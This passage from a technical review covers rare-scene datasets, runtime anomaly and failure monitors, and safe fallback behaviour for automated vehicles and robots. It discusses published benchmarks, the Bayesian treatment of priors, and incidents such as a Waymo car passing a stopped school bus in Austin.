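- *AnchorReasoning* (2026) marks the elements of a rare scene that should affect the driving decision and adds their attributes and meaning.
- *SteerVLA* (2026) selects 11 categories of rare scene from Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, including giving way to an emergency vehicle.
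- *OpenLongTail* (2026) generates extra training views of rare scenes and tests the resulting models in simulation.

The best models in *OpenLongTail* had no collisions in work zones or with uncommon vehicles. Their overall collision rate was 5.6%, equivalent to one collision in 18 runs, so the test may have been very small.

### Missed, misnamed and misread objects

None of these scores directly measures whether an error came from a prior expectation, for example when there is a mattress on the road or a row of cones closing a lane.

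| What the software does | Result in a pixel benchmark | Result in CODA's main score |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the mattress as road | Missed | Missed |
| Confidently labels the mattress "car" | Missed | Found, if the box fits |
| Detects every cone but takes the lane to be open | No error | No error |

A pixel benchmark gives the same result whether a system misses a mattress or mislabels it, because participants submit only anomaly scores. CODA's main score also ignores the label, since Li and colleagues consider detecting an obstacle more important than naming it. Ignoring the label is reasonable for emergency braking but less so for predicting an object's movement, because the Tempe crash showed that a wrong label can lead to a wrong predicted path.

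The simple baseline of 2021, which flags a pixel when the software's confidence in its most likely label is low, provides indirect evidence. On the anomaly track it reached an AP of only 28%, while random scores would give about 14%, the share of anomalous pixels. Low confidence was therefore a poor guide to unfamiliar objects. The software often assigned them a familiar label with high confidence. A strong prior would have this effect, but so would badly calibrated confidence.

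To show that errors follow the prior, researchers need to know which wrong label the software gave and compare it with what the training data made likely. The standard scores for these sets do not report the wrong label. Three of the sets have labels that would support such a study:

- CODA gives the true class of nearly every object, so researchers could rerun a detector and count how often it calls a dog a pedestrian.
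- PANIC, another set that Delić and colleagues used, gives a category for each anomaly.
- ISSU labels familiar classes alongside anomalies. Researchers could use it to count which familiar classes absorb the anomalies, but it puts all the anomalies in one class.

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that RoadObstacle21, the obstacle dataset from *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, gives 31 types of object the single label "obstacle". A researcher could still see which wrong labels the software gave these objects, but could not sort the errors by type of object without relabelling the images.

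Researchers can test whether expectation caused a wrong label by changing the prior while keeping the image the same. Counting wrong labels would not be enough, because a camper van labelled "truck" may simply look like a truck. The test is unusually easy with SAFe, the method by Delić and colleagues, because its classifier applies Bayes' rule with an explicit prior, taken from how often each class occurs in the training images. If cars are ten times as common as buses in those images, and the features of a strange vehicle favour "bus" by 5 to 1, the classifier will label it "car". If the label changes to "bus" when researchers set the two priors equal, class frequency decided the original label. This would test only the explicit prior, since expectations are also built into the pretrained model that supplies the features.

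Few datasets cover familiar objects in unexpected places. Mu and colleagues argue that existing methods detect unfamiliar textures and so miss a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the lane. They created over 6,000 training images by moving background objects in Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Adding these images to the training data raised average precision from 92.1% to 94.1% on a set of web photographs. But those photographs mostly show unfamiliar objects, so the gain does not measure how well the model handles misplaced familiar ones.

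### Coverage of the real cases

Four of the cases from earlier sections show how much these datasets leave out.

| Case | Datasets that score objects | Datasets that score driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer crossing side-on (Williston) | "Truck" is a familiar class, so flagging it counts as a false alarm in the anomaly track | Waymo's set includes oncoming vehicles that cut across the car's path |
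| Person pushing a bicycle (Tempe) | "Person" and "bicycle" are both familiar classes | Waymo's set includes pedestrians who behave unexpectedly |
| Pickup towed at an angle (Phoenix) | A familiar vehicle, unusual mainly in how it moves | No category of its own in Waymo's set |
| Cones across a lane (Bay Area) | CODA contains many cones, labelled as separate objects | Waymo's set and KITScenes include construction zones |

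In the obstacle track, anything on the road counts as an obstacle, familiar or not, so the track should in principle cover the trailer. But its obstacles are small objects with road visible all around them, while a trailer can block the entire road.

Lost and Found was originally more relevant to the Tempe crash because it labelled children and bicycles as obstacles. Chan and colleagues removed those images, along with some that had invalid labels, reducing the test set from 1,203 images to 1,043. The Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found also leaves out familiar objects such as people, according to *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020). Removing them made sense for a test of unfamiliar classes, since Cityscapes includes people and bicycles. But software that has both classes can still fail to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, as Uber's did.

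The driving datasets cover the cases better, but mostly group them into broad categories. A high average score for "construction" does not show that a model can recognise a lane closure on a fast road at night. When a model plans a wrong path, it is also unclear, as with Waymo's recall, whether the model missed the closure or gave it too low a priority.

### Surprises that someone thought of

Every method of building these datasets limits the surprises they can contain. Staged scenes are limited to objects the researchers brought, and simulated scenes to objects in the model library. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their images are "not even close to sufficient" to represent every type of anomaly.

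This problem can also affect mining, even though the scenes really happened, because the search depends on software that has its own priors. CODA's filters keep objects that the detector missed and discard those that it confidently misclassified. If the detector classifies an overturned trailer as an ordinary truck, or the background model classifies it as a building, the filters remove the trailer before anyone looks at the scene. They therefore tend to remove the errors that would reveal the most about priors.

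Li and colleagues measured part of this loss. They ran their search on 309 scenes that people had selected without it. It found only 45% of even the large objects when a box had to overlap the correct one by at least half, and 64% under a looser rule. Waymo's 0.03% has the same limitation, because it counts only the rare scenes that the search caught. Checking a random sample of the rejected footage by hand would show how many the search missed, but at a rate of 0.03%, reviewers would have to watch more than 3,000 miles of ordinary driving to find one mile of rare scenes.

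Objects missing from the list of 19 classes may still be familiar to today's models. SAFe, for example, uses image models pretrained on vast collections of pictures, which probably include cows, sleighs and most other objects in these tests. High scores may show that a model can identify familiar objects that are missing from the list, which is useful but easier than detecting objects it has never seen.

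Automated vehicles can mishandle hazards that their developers anticipated. Waymo's search criteria in 2025 included flooded roads, route changes caused by construction, and uniformed people directing traffic. By November 2026, the company had filed recalls involving all three. The search criteria show that Waymo knew these situations occurred, but the public dataset does not show what its own cars had learned from.

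## Detecting that a scene contradicts expectations

No dataset can contain every surprise, so researchers also try to detect surprises while a vehicle or robot is operating. A runtime monitor is a separate check that flags inputs or behaviour the main system may be mishandling. Most monitors check for one of four things.

| Warning sign | Input | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar data | Numbers inside the perception network | Distance from the values typical of training |
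| Disagreement | Several sensors, or a predicted and a measured path | Size of the mismatch |
| Little use of the image | The model's answers with and without the image | Change in the answers |
| A scene that makes no sense | A description, image or video of the scene | Judgement by a language model or VLM, or similarity to normal scenes |

The output is usually a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

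### Distance from familiar data

A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. Images that resemble the training data usually have similar features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the current features are from normal:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current list of features and μ is the average list over the training data. Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With a single feature, d is the number of standard deviations between f and μ.

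With several features, the distance also reflects unusual combinations of values. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image one standard deviation above average on both features has a d² of about 1. An image one standard deviation above average on the first feature and one below on the second has a d² of 20, although neither value is unusual by itself.

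*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to robot VLAs. Its monitor reads the model's features just before the model outputs its planned movements, calculates a distance for each step of the plan and reports the largest. The monitor needs no recordings of failures, which are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect.

Distance scores measure unfamiliarity rather than danger. A robot may cope well with a new tablecloth but fail in a scene that looks ordinary. The scores are also poorly suited to semantic anomalies, in which familiar objects are combined in an unfamiliar way that changes their meaning, such as traffic lights carried on a truck. The lights and the truck both resemble the training data, so the scene's features may look normal too.

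### Disagreement between sensors, labels and movement

Two measurements of the same thing should agree, so a mismatch can reveal a perception error. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) cites earlier methods that compare cameras with lidar or check that results stay consistent over time. A simple check of this kind ended the Cruise car's second movement in October 2023, when one wheel's rotation stopped matching the others'.

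Comparing predicted with measured movement could have given an early warning in Tempe. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software predicted that the woman would stay still, but she walked about 6 feet. If the lidar positions were accurate to within a foot or so, measurement error could not explain the difference. The car still had ample room to stop. But a monitor making this comparison would have needed its own record of her positions, because the main software discarded them whenever it changed her label.

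Robot monitors can compare a model's successive plans. A VLA typically plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so the old and new plans overlap. Seligmann and colleagues' second check measures the mismatch in the overlap, adjusts it for the speed of the movement and raises an alarm if the mismatch persists. They tested both checks on six physical tasks with two VLAs, using about 80 runs for each task. With the model X-VLA, the plan check scored higher than the first check, the distance score, on a block task (0.92 against 0.83 on a measure that combines precision and recall) but lower on a drawer task (0.83 against 0.90).

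You can't tell from a mismatch alone which source is wrong. The agreement rule in the Williston car treated disagreement between camera and radar as a reason not to brake, whereas a monitor would treat it as a reason to raise an alarm. When every source agrees on the wrong interpretation, there is no mismatch to detect. Camera and lidar can agree that there are traffic lights ahead when the lights are being carried as cargo, and a robot arm acting on habit can plan the same smooth movement towards the wrong object every time.

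### Answers that hardly depend on the image

A monitor can run a model once with the camera image and once with a blank one. If the answer without the image reflects the model's prior, Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence that the model took from the image:

effective likelihood ratio = odds with the image / odds without it

Suppose a model gives odds of 9 to 1 that a lane is open with the image and 8 to 1 without it. The image has multiplied the odds by only about 1.1, so if a barrier is blocking the lane, it has had almost no effect on the model's estimate.

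However, the same small change would be harmless on an open road, where the image confirms a correct prior. The monitor cannot distinguish these cases without information about what the image shows. In Cercola and colleagues' offline experiments on Alpamayo-1.5, blacking out the cameras had far less effect than removing the motion history, on unusual clips as well as on the other recordings. The comparison showed that the model generally relied more on motion history than on the cameras, but it would be a poor way to identify unusual drives.

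A blank image is abnormal input, so the model's answer to it may not reflect its usual prior. Two of the models in DriveBench scored below chance when given black images. Degrading the image is a milder test, but the monitor should then compare the model's answers and not just its confidence, because confidence did not fall in step with accuracy when Mammen and colleagues added glare. Either test requires at least one extra run of the model.

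### Asking a language model what could mislead the car

Elhafsi and colleagues introduced monitors that reason about meaning. They wanted to catch errors like two reported in Teslas, which involved unlit traffic lights on a truck and a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard.

Twice a second, an object detector described the scene in words, including each object's location. A large language model, text-davinci-003, then followed a prompt to consider the objects one by one and judge whether each was common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. One worked example in the prompt was a pedestrian's bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light. The language model then classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

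The researchers tested the monitor on 69 drives in the CARLA simulator. Some drives included billboards with stop signs, trucks carrying traffic lights, or strange objects such as an elephant or a boat. The researchers also compared the monitor with a Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, a score that estimates how uncertain an object detector is.

| Monitor | Anomalies detected (of 50) | False alarms |
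|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model with perfect descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The scoring was generous because a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection, while false alarms were counted separately for each observation. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would also detect 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. Chance cannot explain the whole result, because the Mahalanobis distance had almost the same false-alarm rate but detected only about half of the anomalies. Even so, a 22% false-alarm rate at two observations a second means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds.

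Most of the errors came from the descriptions. The object detector sometimes reported billboards where there were none, perhaps because it had not been trained on simulated images. Other errors came from the language model, which once flagged "a building by the road" and classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal because the car should be able to obey stop signs. In both cases, changing the order of the objects in the description reversed the classification.

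A second experiment tested whether strange scenes cause failures. A simulated robot arm had to put blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects chosen to resemble a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and 16% of the neutral ones. But with the confusing objects present, it raised alarms in 83% of the runs that failed and 90% of those that succeeded. Its alarms mostly matched human intuition about the scene but did not usefully predict whether the robot would fail.

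### A fast check followed by a slow one

A language model that writes out its reasoning can take many seconds to respond, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) proposes using one only when a faster check raises an alarm. The faster check compares each scene with the robot's past experience.

The fast check uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model produces to represent the meaning of a text or image. Similar scenes have embeddings that point in similar directions. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

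s = −max (e · eᵢ) / (|e| |eᵢ|)

where e is the embedding of the current scene and the eᵢ are stored embeddings of normal scenes. The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so a scene unlike anything in the store gets a high score. In the reported tests, the researchers used the five most similar scenes instead of only the closest. They set the threshold at the value that 95% of normal scenes stayed below.

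On the simulated driving scenes from 2023, the best text embeddings, from the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, detected 95% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate. GPT-4, answering directly, detected 74% with a 19% false alarm rate. These results assumed perfect descriptions of the objects. Embeddings taken directly from the images don't require that assumption, and they detected 86% with a 5% false alarm rate. But when the stored scenes came only from routes without anomalies, the false alarm rate rose to 57%, because the monitor flagged unfamiliar-looking streets as anomalies.

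On a small computer suitable for a drone, object detection took 0.025 seconds and the Mistral embedding 0.32 seconds. A smaller embedding model took 0.028 seconds but detected 69% of the anomalies. GPT-4, accessed over the internet, took about 19 seconds when it reasoned step by step.

The slow stage determines whether an anomaly requires action. In text scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for action on 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. In a trial with a physical drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast check, and the slow model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, correctly let the drone land as planned.

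### Stricter scoring and tests on video

Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, reused the simulated driving scenes but scored every frame separately. With this scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4o detected only 33% of anomalous frames, with 3% false alarms. It recognised most of the strange objects but flagged only 12% of the frames with a stop sign pictured on a billboard.

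One monitor compared small patches of the image with patches from normal scenes. It detected 36% of anomalous frames and raised false alarms on 49% of normal ones, which is worse than guessing. It reacted more to visual novelty than to meaning. In one scene, it flagged an unfamiliar pickup truck but not the traffic lights the truck was carrying. Grouping the patches by object and removing small isolated alarms raised detection to 44% and cut false alarms to 17%.

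Two studies from 2026 used video. In one of them, *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model from NVIDIA five-frame windows from clips made for the British driving theory test. The model detected 77% of hazards in about half a second, but it also raised false alarms on 47% of normal windows. Storing its weights in a more compact 4-bit format cut detection to 11%, although the same format had slightly outperformed an 8-bit one on still images of road damage. A developer who compressed a monitor to fit a car's computer and tested it only on still images could make it miss most hazards without noticing.

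In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) judge the car's response as well as the scene. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign rather than brake for it. Their vision-language model (VLM) is given the start of a clip and selects the action the car should take (continue, slow, stop or wait). The monitor then compares that action with the car's estimated movement.

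On 235 generated clips, the method detected 77% of wrong responses, with 12% false alarms. Given only the video, the same VLM detected 54%, with 7% false alarms. The researchers used these same clips to choose part of the prompt from more than 30 wordings, so performance on new scenes may be lower. In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the median delay was 47 seconds, which is much too slow for driving, but the method is useful for reviewing recordings.

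### Failure detectors inside robot models

A robot monitor can also be trained to recognize failure directly from a model's internal features. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), not to be confused with the image classifier SAFe, trained a small network on the features of VLAs during successful and failed runs. The network outputs a failure score at each moment and adds less than a millisecond of processing time. Across four simulated settings, a failed run on an unfamiliar task scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a Mahalanobis score, the figure was 80% on familiar tasks but only 67% on unfamiliar ones.

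A useful alarm has to come before the mistake, which is harder. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the failure. They scored monitors by the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Guessing would score at most 20%.

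On simulated skills absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39%, the better version of Gu and colleagues' monitor scored 30%, and three monitors that look for inconsistent actions, including *FailureSpot* (2026), scored between 14% and 22%. On unfamiliar tasks with a physical robot, VLA-TuG scored 26% and Gu and colleagues' monitor scored 25%, both only slightly better than guessing.

These detectors could in principle catch failures in which a model's expectations override the evidence, even when its actions don't reveal the problem. For example, obstacles were detectable from Alpamayo-1.5's features even though its planned paths ran into them. But Podolinsky and colleagues' study categorizes failures by what went wrong, such as a bad grasp, rather than by cause, so its results don't show how often the monitor catches such failures.

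### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, and a monitor detects 99% of anomalies with false alarms on 1% of normal scenes. In 10,000 scenes, it will raise about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. In odds form, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and an alarm multiplies them by 99 / 1, which gives about 1 to 101. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula:

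share of alarms that are real = π × D / (π × D + (1 − π) × F)

where π is the share of scenes that are anomalous, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. When anomalies are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection. Raising D from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing, while cutting F from 1% to 0.01% makes about half of the alarms real.

The table applies the formula to published results, assuming that one scene in 10,000 is anomalous. The tests used different scenes and units, so the table is not a fair ranking of the monitors.

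| Monitor | Detection | False alarms | Delay | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, text embeddings | 95% | 5% | 0.35 seconds | 1 in 530 |
| GPT-4o, tested by Ronecker and colleagues | 33% | 3% | – | 1 in 910 |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77% | 12% | 47 seconds | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ronecker and colleagues, image embeddings by object | 44% | 17% | – | 1 in 3,900 |
| Runwal and colleagues, video | 77% | 47% | 0.5 seconds | 1 in 6,000 |

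Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many anomalies. Runwal and colleagues report that 83% of their monitor's alarms on still images were correct, which meets their safety target of 80%. But 79% of the test images showed road damage, so flagging every image would have scored almost as well.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01% if the errors were independent, but they rarely are. A billboard that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. A second stage that uses different information should help more. If Sinha and colleagues' fast and slow stages had their reported rates on the same scenes and made errors independently, about one alarm in 60 would be real, but together they would miss 15% of the dangerous anomalies.

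If only one alarm in 100 is real, whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the vehicle responds. By the cost rule for braking, acting on such an alarm is worthwhile if failing to respond to a real problem is more than about 100 times as bad as responding needlessly. Slowing gently might meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway probably would not.

### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

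Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that limits false alarms without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. The developer needs successful runs that were not used to train the monitor. In a simple version with 99 such runs, the developer records the highest score in each, sorts the 99 values and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. The highest score from a new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

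Gu and colleagues and *FailureSpot* use a threshold that changes during the task. A robot's failure score may rise even during a normal grasp, so a fixed threshold would have to stay above that level for the whole run.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it, because the calculation never uses a failed run. The guarantee also holds only on average across new runs, so the false alarm rate may be much higher in some kinds of scene than in others.

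Above all, the new runs must resemble the calibration runs. Sinha and colleagues' image-embedding test used a similar percentile threshold, set to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate rose to 57% on unfamiliar routes. This is a problem for a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar conditions.

To reduce the mismatch, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. On a physical robot running π0-FAST, this raised the detection score from 0.55 to 0.67. That score covers only nine threshold settings, so it is not comparable with Gu and colleagues' 78%. The method also depends on the developer anticipating the right changes.

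Podolinsky and colleagues use failed runs alongside successful ones to calibrate for missed failures as well as false alarms. If no threshold can meet the limits on both, their method returns no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. In the remaining experiments, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those experiments, whereas the older conformal methods met their false-alarm limits in at most 21% of experiments. Part of this advantage may come from excluding the hardest cases, but knowing that no threshold meets both limits helps a developer decide whether to deploy the monitor.

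Limits on missed failures and false alarms also set a minimum for the share of alarms that are real, which was 58% to 71% in these experiments. That minimum depends on how often the robot fails. If a detector catches 60% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of successful runs, four in five alarms are real when the robot fails in half its runs, but only about one in 26 when it fails in one run in 100.

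### When the monitor shares the expectation

A monitor needs general knowledge to recognise that traffic lights carried on a truck do not control traffic. But the monitor and the main system may have learned the same expectations from similar data, in which case the monitor may fail on the same scenes.

The detection rate that matters for a monitor is its rate on scenes the main system gets wrong, which its overall rate does not reveal. Suppose a car misreads 10 of 100 strange objects, and its monitor detects 80 of the 100. If their errors are independent, the monitor should catch about eight of the car's 10 mistakes. If the monitor's 20 misses include all 10 mistakes, it catches none of them, even though its overall detection rate is still 80%.

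Elhafsi and colleagues found that a language-model monitor raised an alarm in only 9% of the ordinary scenes where the car's object detector made mistakes, compared with 42% of the scenes the detector got right. SCOD caught 80% of the mistakes, with a similar false-alarm rate of 46%. A shared prior may explain why the language model missed so many mistakes, but its input could also be the reason. It received a list of objects from a different detector, and a plausible list contains no sign that the car has misread the scene.

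General knowledge can also lead a monitor to dismiss a real object as a sensor error. In an invented example, a large flat surface appears across a motorway, and sensor faults that look like this are 100 times as common as overturned trailers. Those odds are a reasonable starting point, but a monitor that relies on them alone will discard a real trailer. If the surface stays in both the camera and lidar data for a full second, which a fault would do only once in 1,000 times, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of a trailer.

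Adejumo and colleagues' results fit this concern, although the researchers do not interpret them this way. In the variant with hand-marked decision times, their monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless look-alikes, such as a stop sign on a billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to real hazards in an unusual form, such as a fire hose laid across the road. The prompt told the VLM to distinguish physical hazards from pictures, which may have made it too likely to dismiss real hazards. Other causes are possible, since half of that variant's errors came from one mural scenario and many others involved the difference between slowing and stopping.

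The case for using general knowledge is strongest for semantic anomalies. In the 2023 tests, the language model detected nearly twice as many anomalies as the Mahalanobis distance at almost the same false-alarm rate. Comparing sensors would not reveal a problem with real traffic lights on a truck, and no developer can record every strange combination in advance. A monitor can also be useful when it misidentifies an object. For example, it can still raise an alarm if it mistakes a fire hose for a fallen cable.

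Warning VLMs that images might be altered does not free them from their expectations, and raised their accuracy on CounterCount by only about 4 points. A larger or newer VLM used as a check may have better knowledge and still share the main system's errors. Measurements of distance and movement are a more independent check because they do not depend on what an object usually is, but they cannot show that a stop sign is only a picture.

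These strengths suggest giving general knowledge more power to raise alarms than to cancel them, because a mistaken alarm causes a needless response, while a mistaken dismissal discards sensor evidence. Sinha and colleagues' slow stage can cancel alarms, and in the air-taxi scenarios GPT-4 wrongly dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies. A stricter design would let the language model cancel an alarm only when distance and movement measurements also indicated that the path was clear.

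## Acting safely when a scene seems implausible

When perception software detects something it rates as very unlikely, either the detection is wrong or the scene is unusual. For example, a car that detects a wall across a motorway may have a sensor fault, or it may be approaching an overturned trailer. The car usually has to act before it can determine which, so it needs a response that is acceptable in both cases.

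| Response to the "wall" | If the perception is wrong | If there is a trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | No cost | Collision at full speed |
| Brake as hard as possible | A following car may hit it | The car stops |
| Slow gently and stay ready to brake hard | A short delay | The car stops, if it began early enough |

Of the three responses, only slowing gently avoids a severe outcome in both columns, though it is not the best response to a false report.

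### Avoiding objects without naming them

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. An occupancy grid, a method that Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed for robots in the 1980s, divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the odds that each one contains something solid. A laser pulse that comes back from a cell raises the odds, and a pulse that passes through lowers them:

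log odds after = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

As an invented example, suppose the odds that a cell is occupied start at 1 to 100, and each return multiplies them by 5. After four returns, the odds are about 6 to 1. At ten scans a second this takes 0.4 seconds, and the calculation doesn't use a label.

Many versions of the method cap the odds in both directions. Without a cap, a cell that had been empty for a minute would have so much evidence of emptiness that the car might take another minute to register that something had moved into it.

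A planner can also use an object's measured motion without knowing what the object is. Radar gives the object's closing speed, and the object's past positions give its sideways speed, which is why Uber's later software kept those positions when a label changed. A cautious planner also leaves room for the object to change speed or direction. If an unknown object might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction, it could be 1 metre from its expected position after one second and 9 metres from it after three, which is more than two lanes. Labels can narrow that margin, since a parked trailer will not suddenly move sideways.

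In some scenes, whether a space is occupied is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. Steam and tall grass can return laser pulses but are usually harmless to drive through. The gap between two cones can be clear even though the lane is closed, as in Waymo's freeway recall, and the surface of floodwater may look like a flat road. A check for occupied space is therefore better for rejecting a path than for approving one.

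### Planning for more than one explanation

Many planners choose the most likely explanation and plan for that one. A contingency planner keeps several explanations open and looks for a first move that suits them all:

choose a, b₁, b₂, … to minimise the sum of pᵢ × cost(a, bᵢ)

Here a is what the car does in the next moment, bᵢ is what it does afterwards if explanation i turns out to be true, and pᵢ is the probability of that explanation. For each i, the planner also requires that doing a and then bᵢ is safe if explanation i is true.

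For instance, an object in the lane might have a 95% chance of being a plastic bag and a 5% chance of being a concrete block. If the planner accounts only for the bag, the car drives on. The contingency planner must choose a first move that leaves the car able to stop for the block. The probabilities affect how much delay is acceptable for the sake of comfort in the bag case, but the plan must be safe in the block case regardless.

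*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) tested this idea on a real car taking a left turn that might have been icy. The controller followed its intended path while always keeping a second plan that would work on ice. It approached the turn more cautiously than a standard controller, which made the consequences of meeting ice much less severe.

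Planning over hypotheses protects only against the explanations on its list. If the list for a tow truck and pickup contains only "the pickup will swing into line", the method adds no protection. A generic entry, such as "something solid that may stay where it is", covers many surprises that aren't listed individually.

A robot that guards against a long list of possibilities may be unable to move. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a robot in a dense crowd can classify every path as unsafe and stop. The paper's remedy is to model how people and the robot make room for each other. The robot then relies again on an expectation about behaviour, which is wrong when a person does not make room.

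### Slowing down to gain evidence

Slowing gives the sensors more time before the car must commit itself. If d is the distance to an object, v is the car's speed and b is its hardest braking, the time left before hard braking becomes necessary is

t = (d − v² / 2b) / v

Suppose a car that can brake at up to 7 m/s² is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) when it detects an unclear object 60 metres ahead. The table compares the car's position two seconds later if it holds its speed or brakes gently at 2 m/s².

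| After two seconds | Constant speed | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 m/s | 11 m/s |
| Distance to the object | 30 m | 34 m |
| Distance needed for a hard stop | 16.1 m | 8.6 m |
| Time left before hard braking is necessary | 0.9 s | 2.3 s |

Gentle braking adds about 1.4 seconds, or 14 more lidar scans at ten a second. If the object turns out to be a bag and the car speeds up again at the same rate, the car loses about half a second. If the doubt remains, the car can keep braking gently. A stop from 15 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 56 metres, so the car would stop nearly 4 metres short of the object.

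These figures assume a dry road, brakes that respond at once, and early detection. At 30 m/s, a gentle stop takes 225 metres and a hard stop takes 64 metres, so a car that first detects the object at 60 metres has no time to gather evidence before braking.

More time helps only if the sensors can use it to reduce the uncertainty. Fourteen scans that share the same error are little more useful than one, and a camera cannot measure the depth of muddy water however long it records. The car therefore needs a default for uncertainty it cannot resolve, such as treating the object as solid or the water as too deep to cross.

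### When a safe stop is not safe

The usual last resort is to stop. Engineers call the resulting stable, stopped state a "minimal risk condition", while the UN's new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the UN rules require a vehicle that relies on a person to take over as a fallback to enter this state by itself if that person does not respond.

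The remaining risk depends on where the car stops. A motorway lane just beyond a bend, a level crossing and the exit of a fire station are all bad places to stop. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE objected that the draft UN text did not define an unsafe stopping place. Its comment, *ADS* (2026), added that the draft did not require manufacturers to report stops in such places or conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre.

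Pulling over can be worse than staying put, because the car must move using the perception that is in doubt. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car hit a student near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries. After any possible contact with a person, staying still until someone has checked is the better default, even if the car blocks a lane.

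Stopping a robot can also be unsafe. A fixed arm can usually hold its position, but a legged robot may fall if it cuts power to its motors, and an arm that freezes while pressing against someone will keep pressing. Developers have to define a safe stop for each task instead of relying on one emergency button.

### Asking a person: the Austin school buses

A stopped vehicle can request help from a human. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote agents answer requests from the cars, and the software may use or reject their advice. The agents do not watch the cars continuously or drive them. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends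 use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence, based on video evidence:

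1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.
2. The car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus.
4. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car's first response was right, and its question suggests that its software had at least identified the correct interpretation as possible. The human agent's answer then moved the car from a safe state to an unsafe one. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake, so it is too early to blame an expectation, a poor image or a delay in the connection.

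A car could use Bayes' rule to treat such an answer as evidence instead of permission. Suppose its own perception gives odds of 4 to 1 that the signals are active, and agents answer wrongly once in 50 times. A "No" divides the odds by 49, which leaves a probability of about 0.08 that the signals are active. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should drive on only if that probability is below about 0.01, so it should keep waiting. A second, independent "No" would bring the probability below that threshold. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture would not be independent, so the car might do better to wait until the stop arms fold or the bus moves away.

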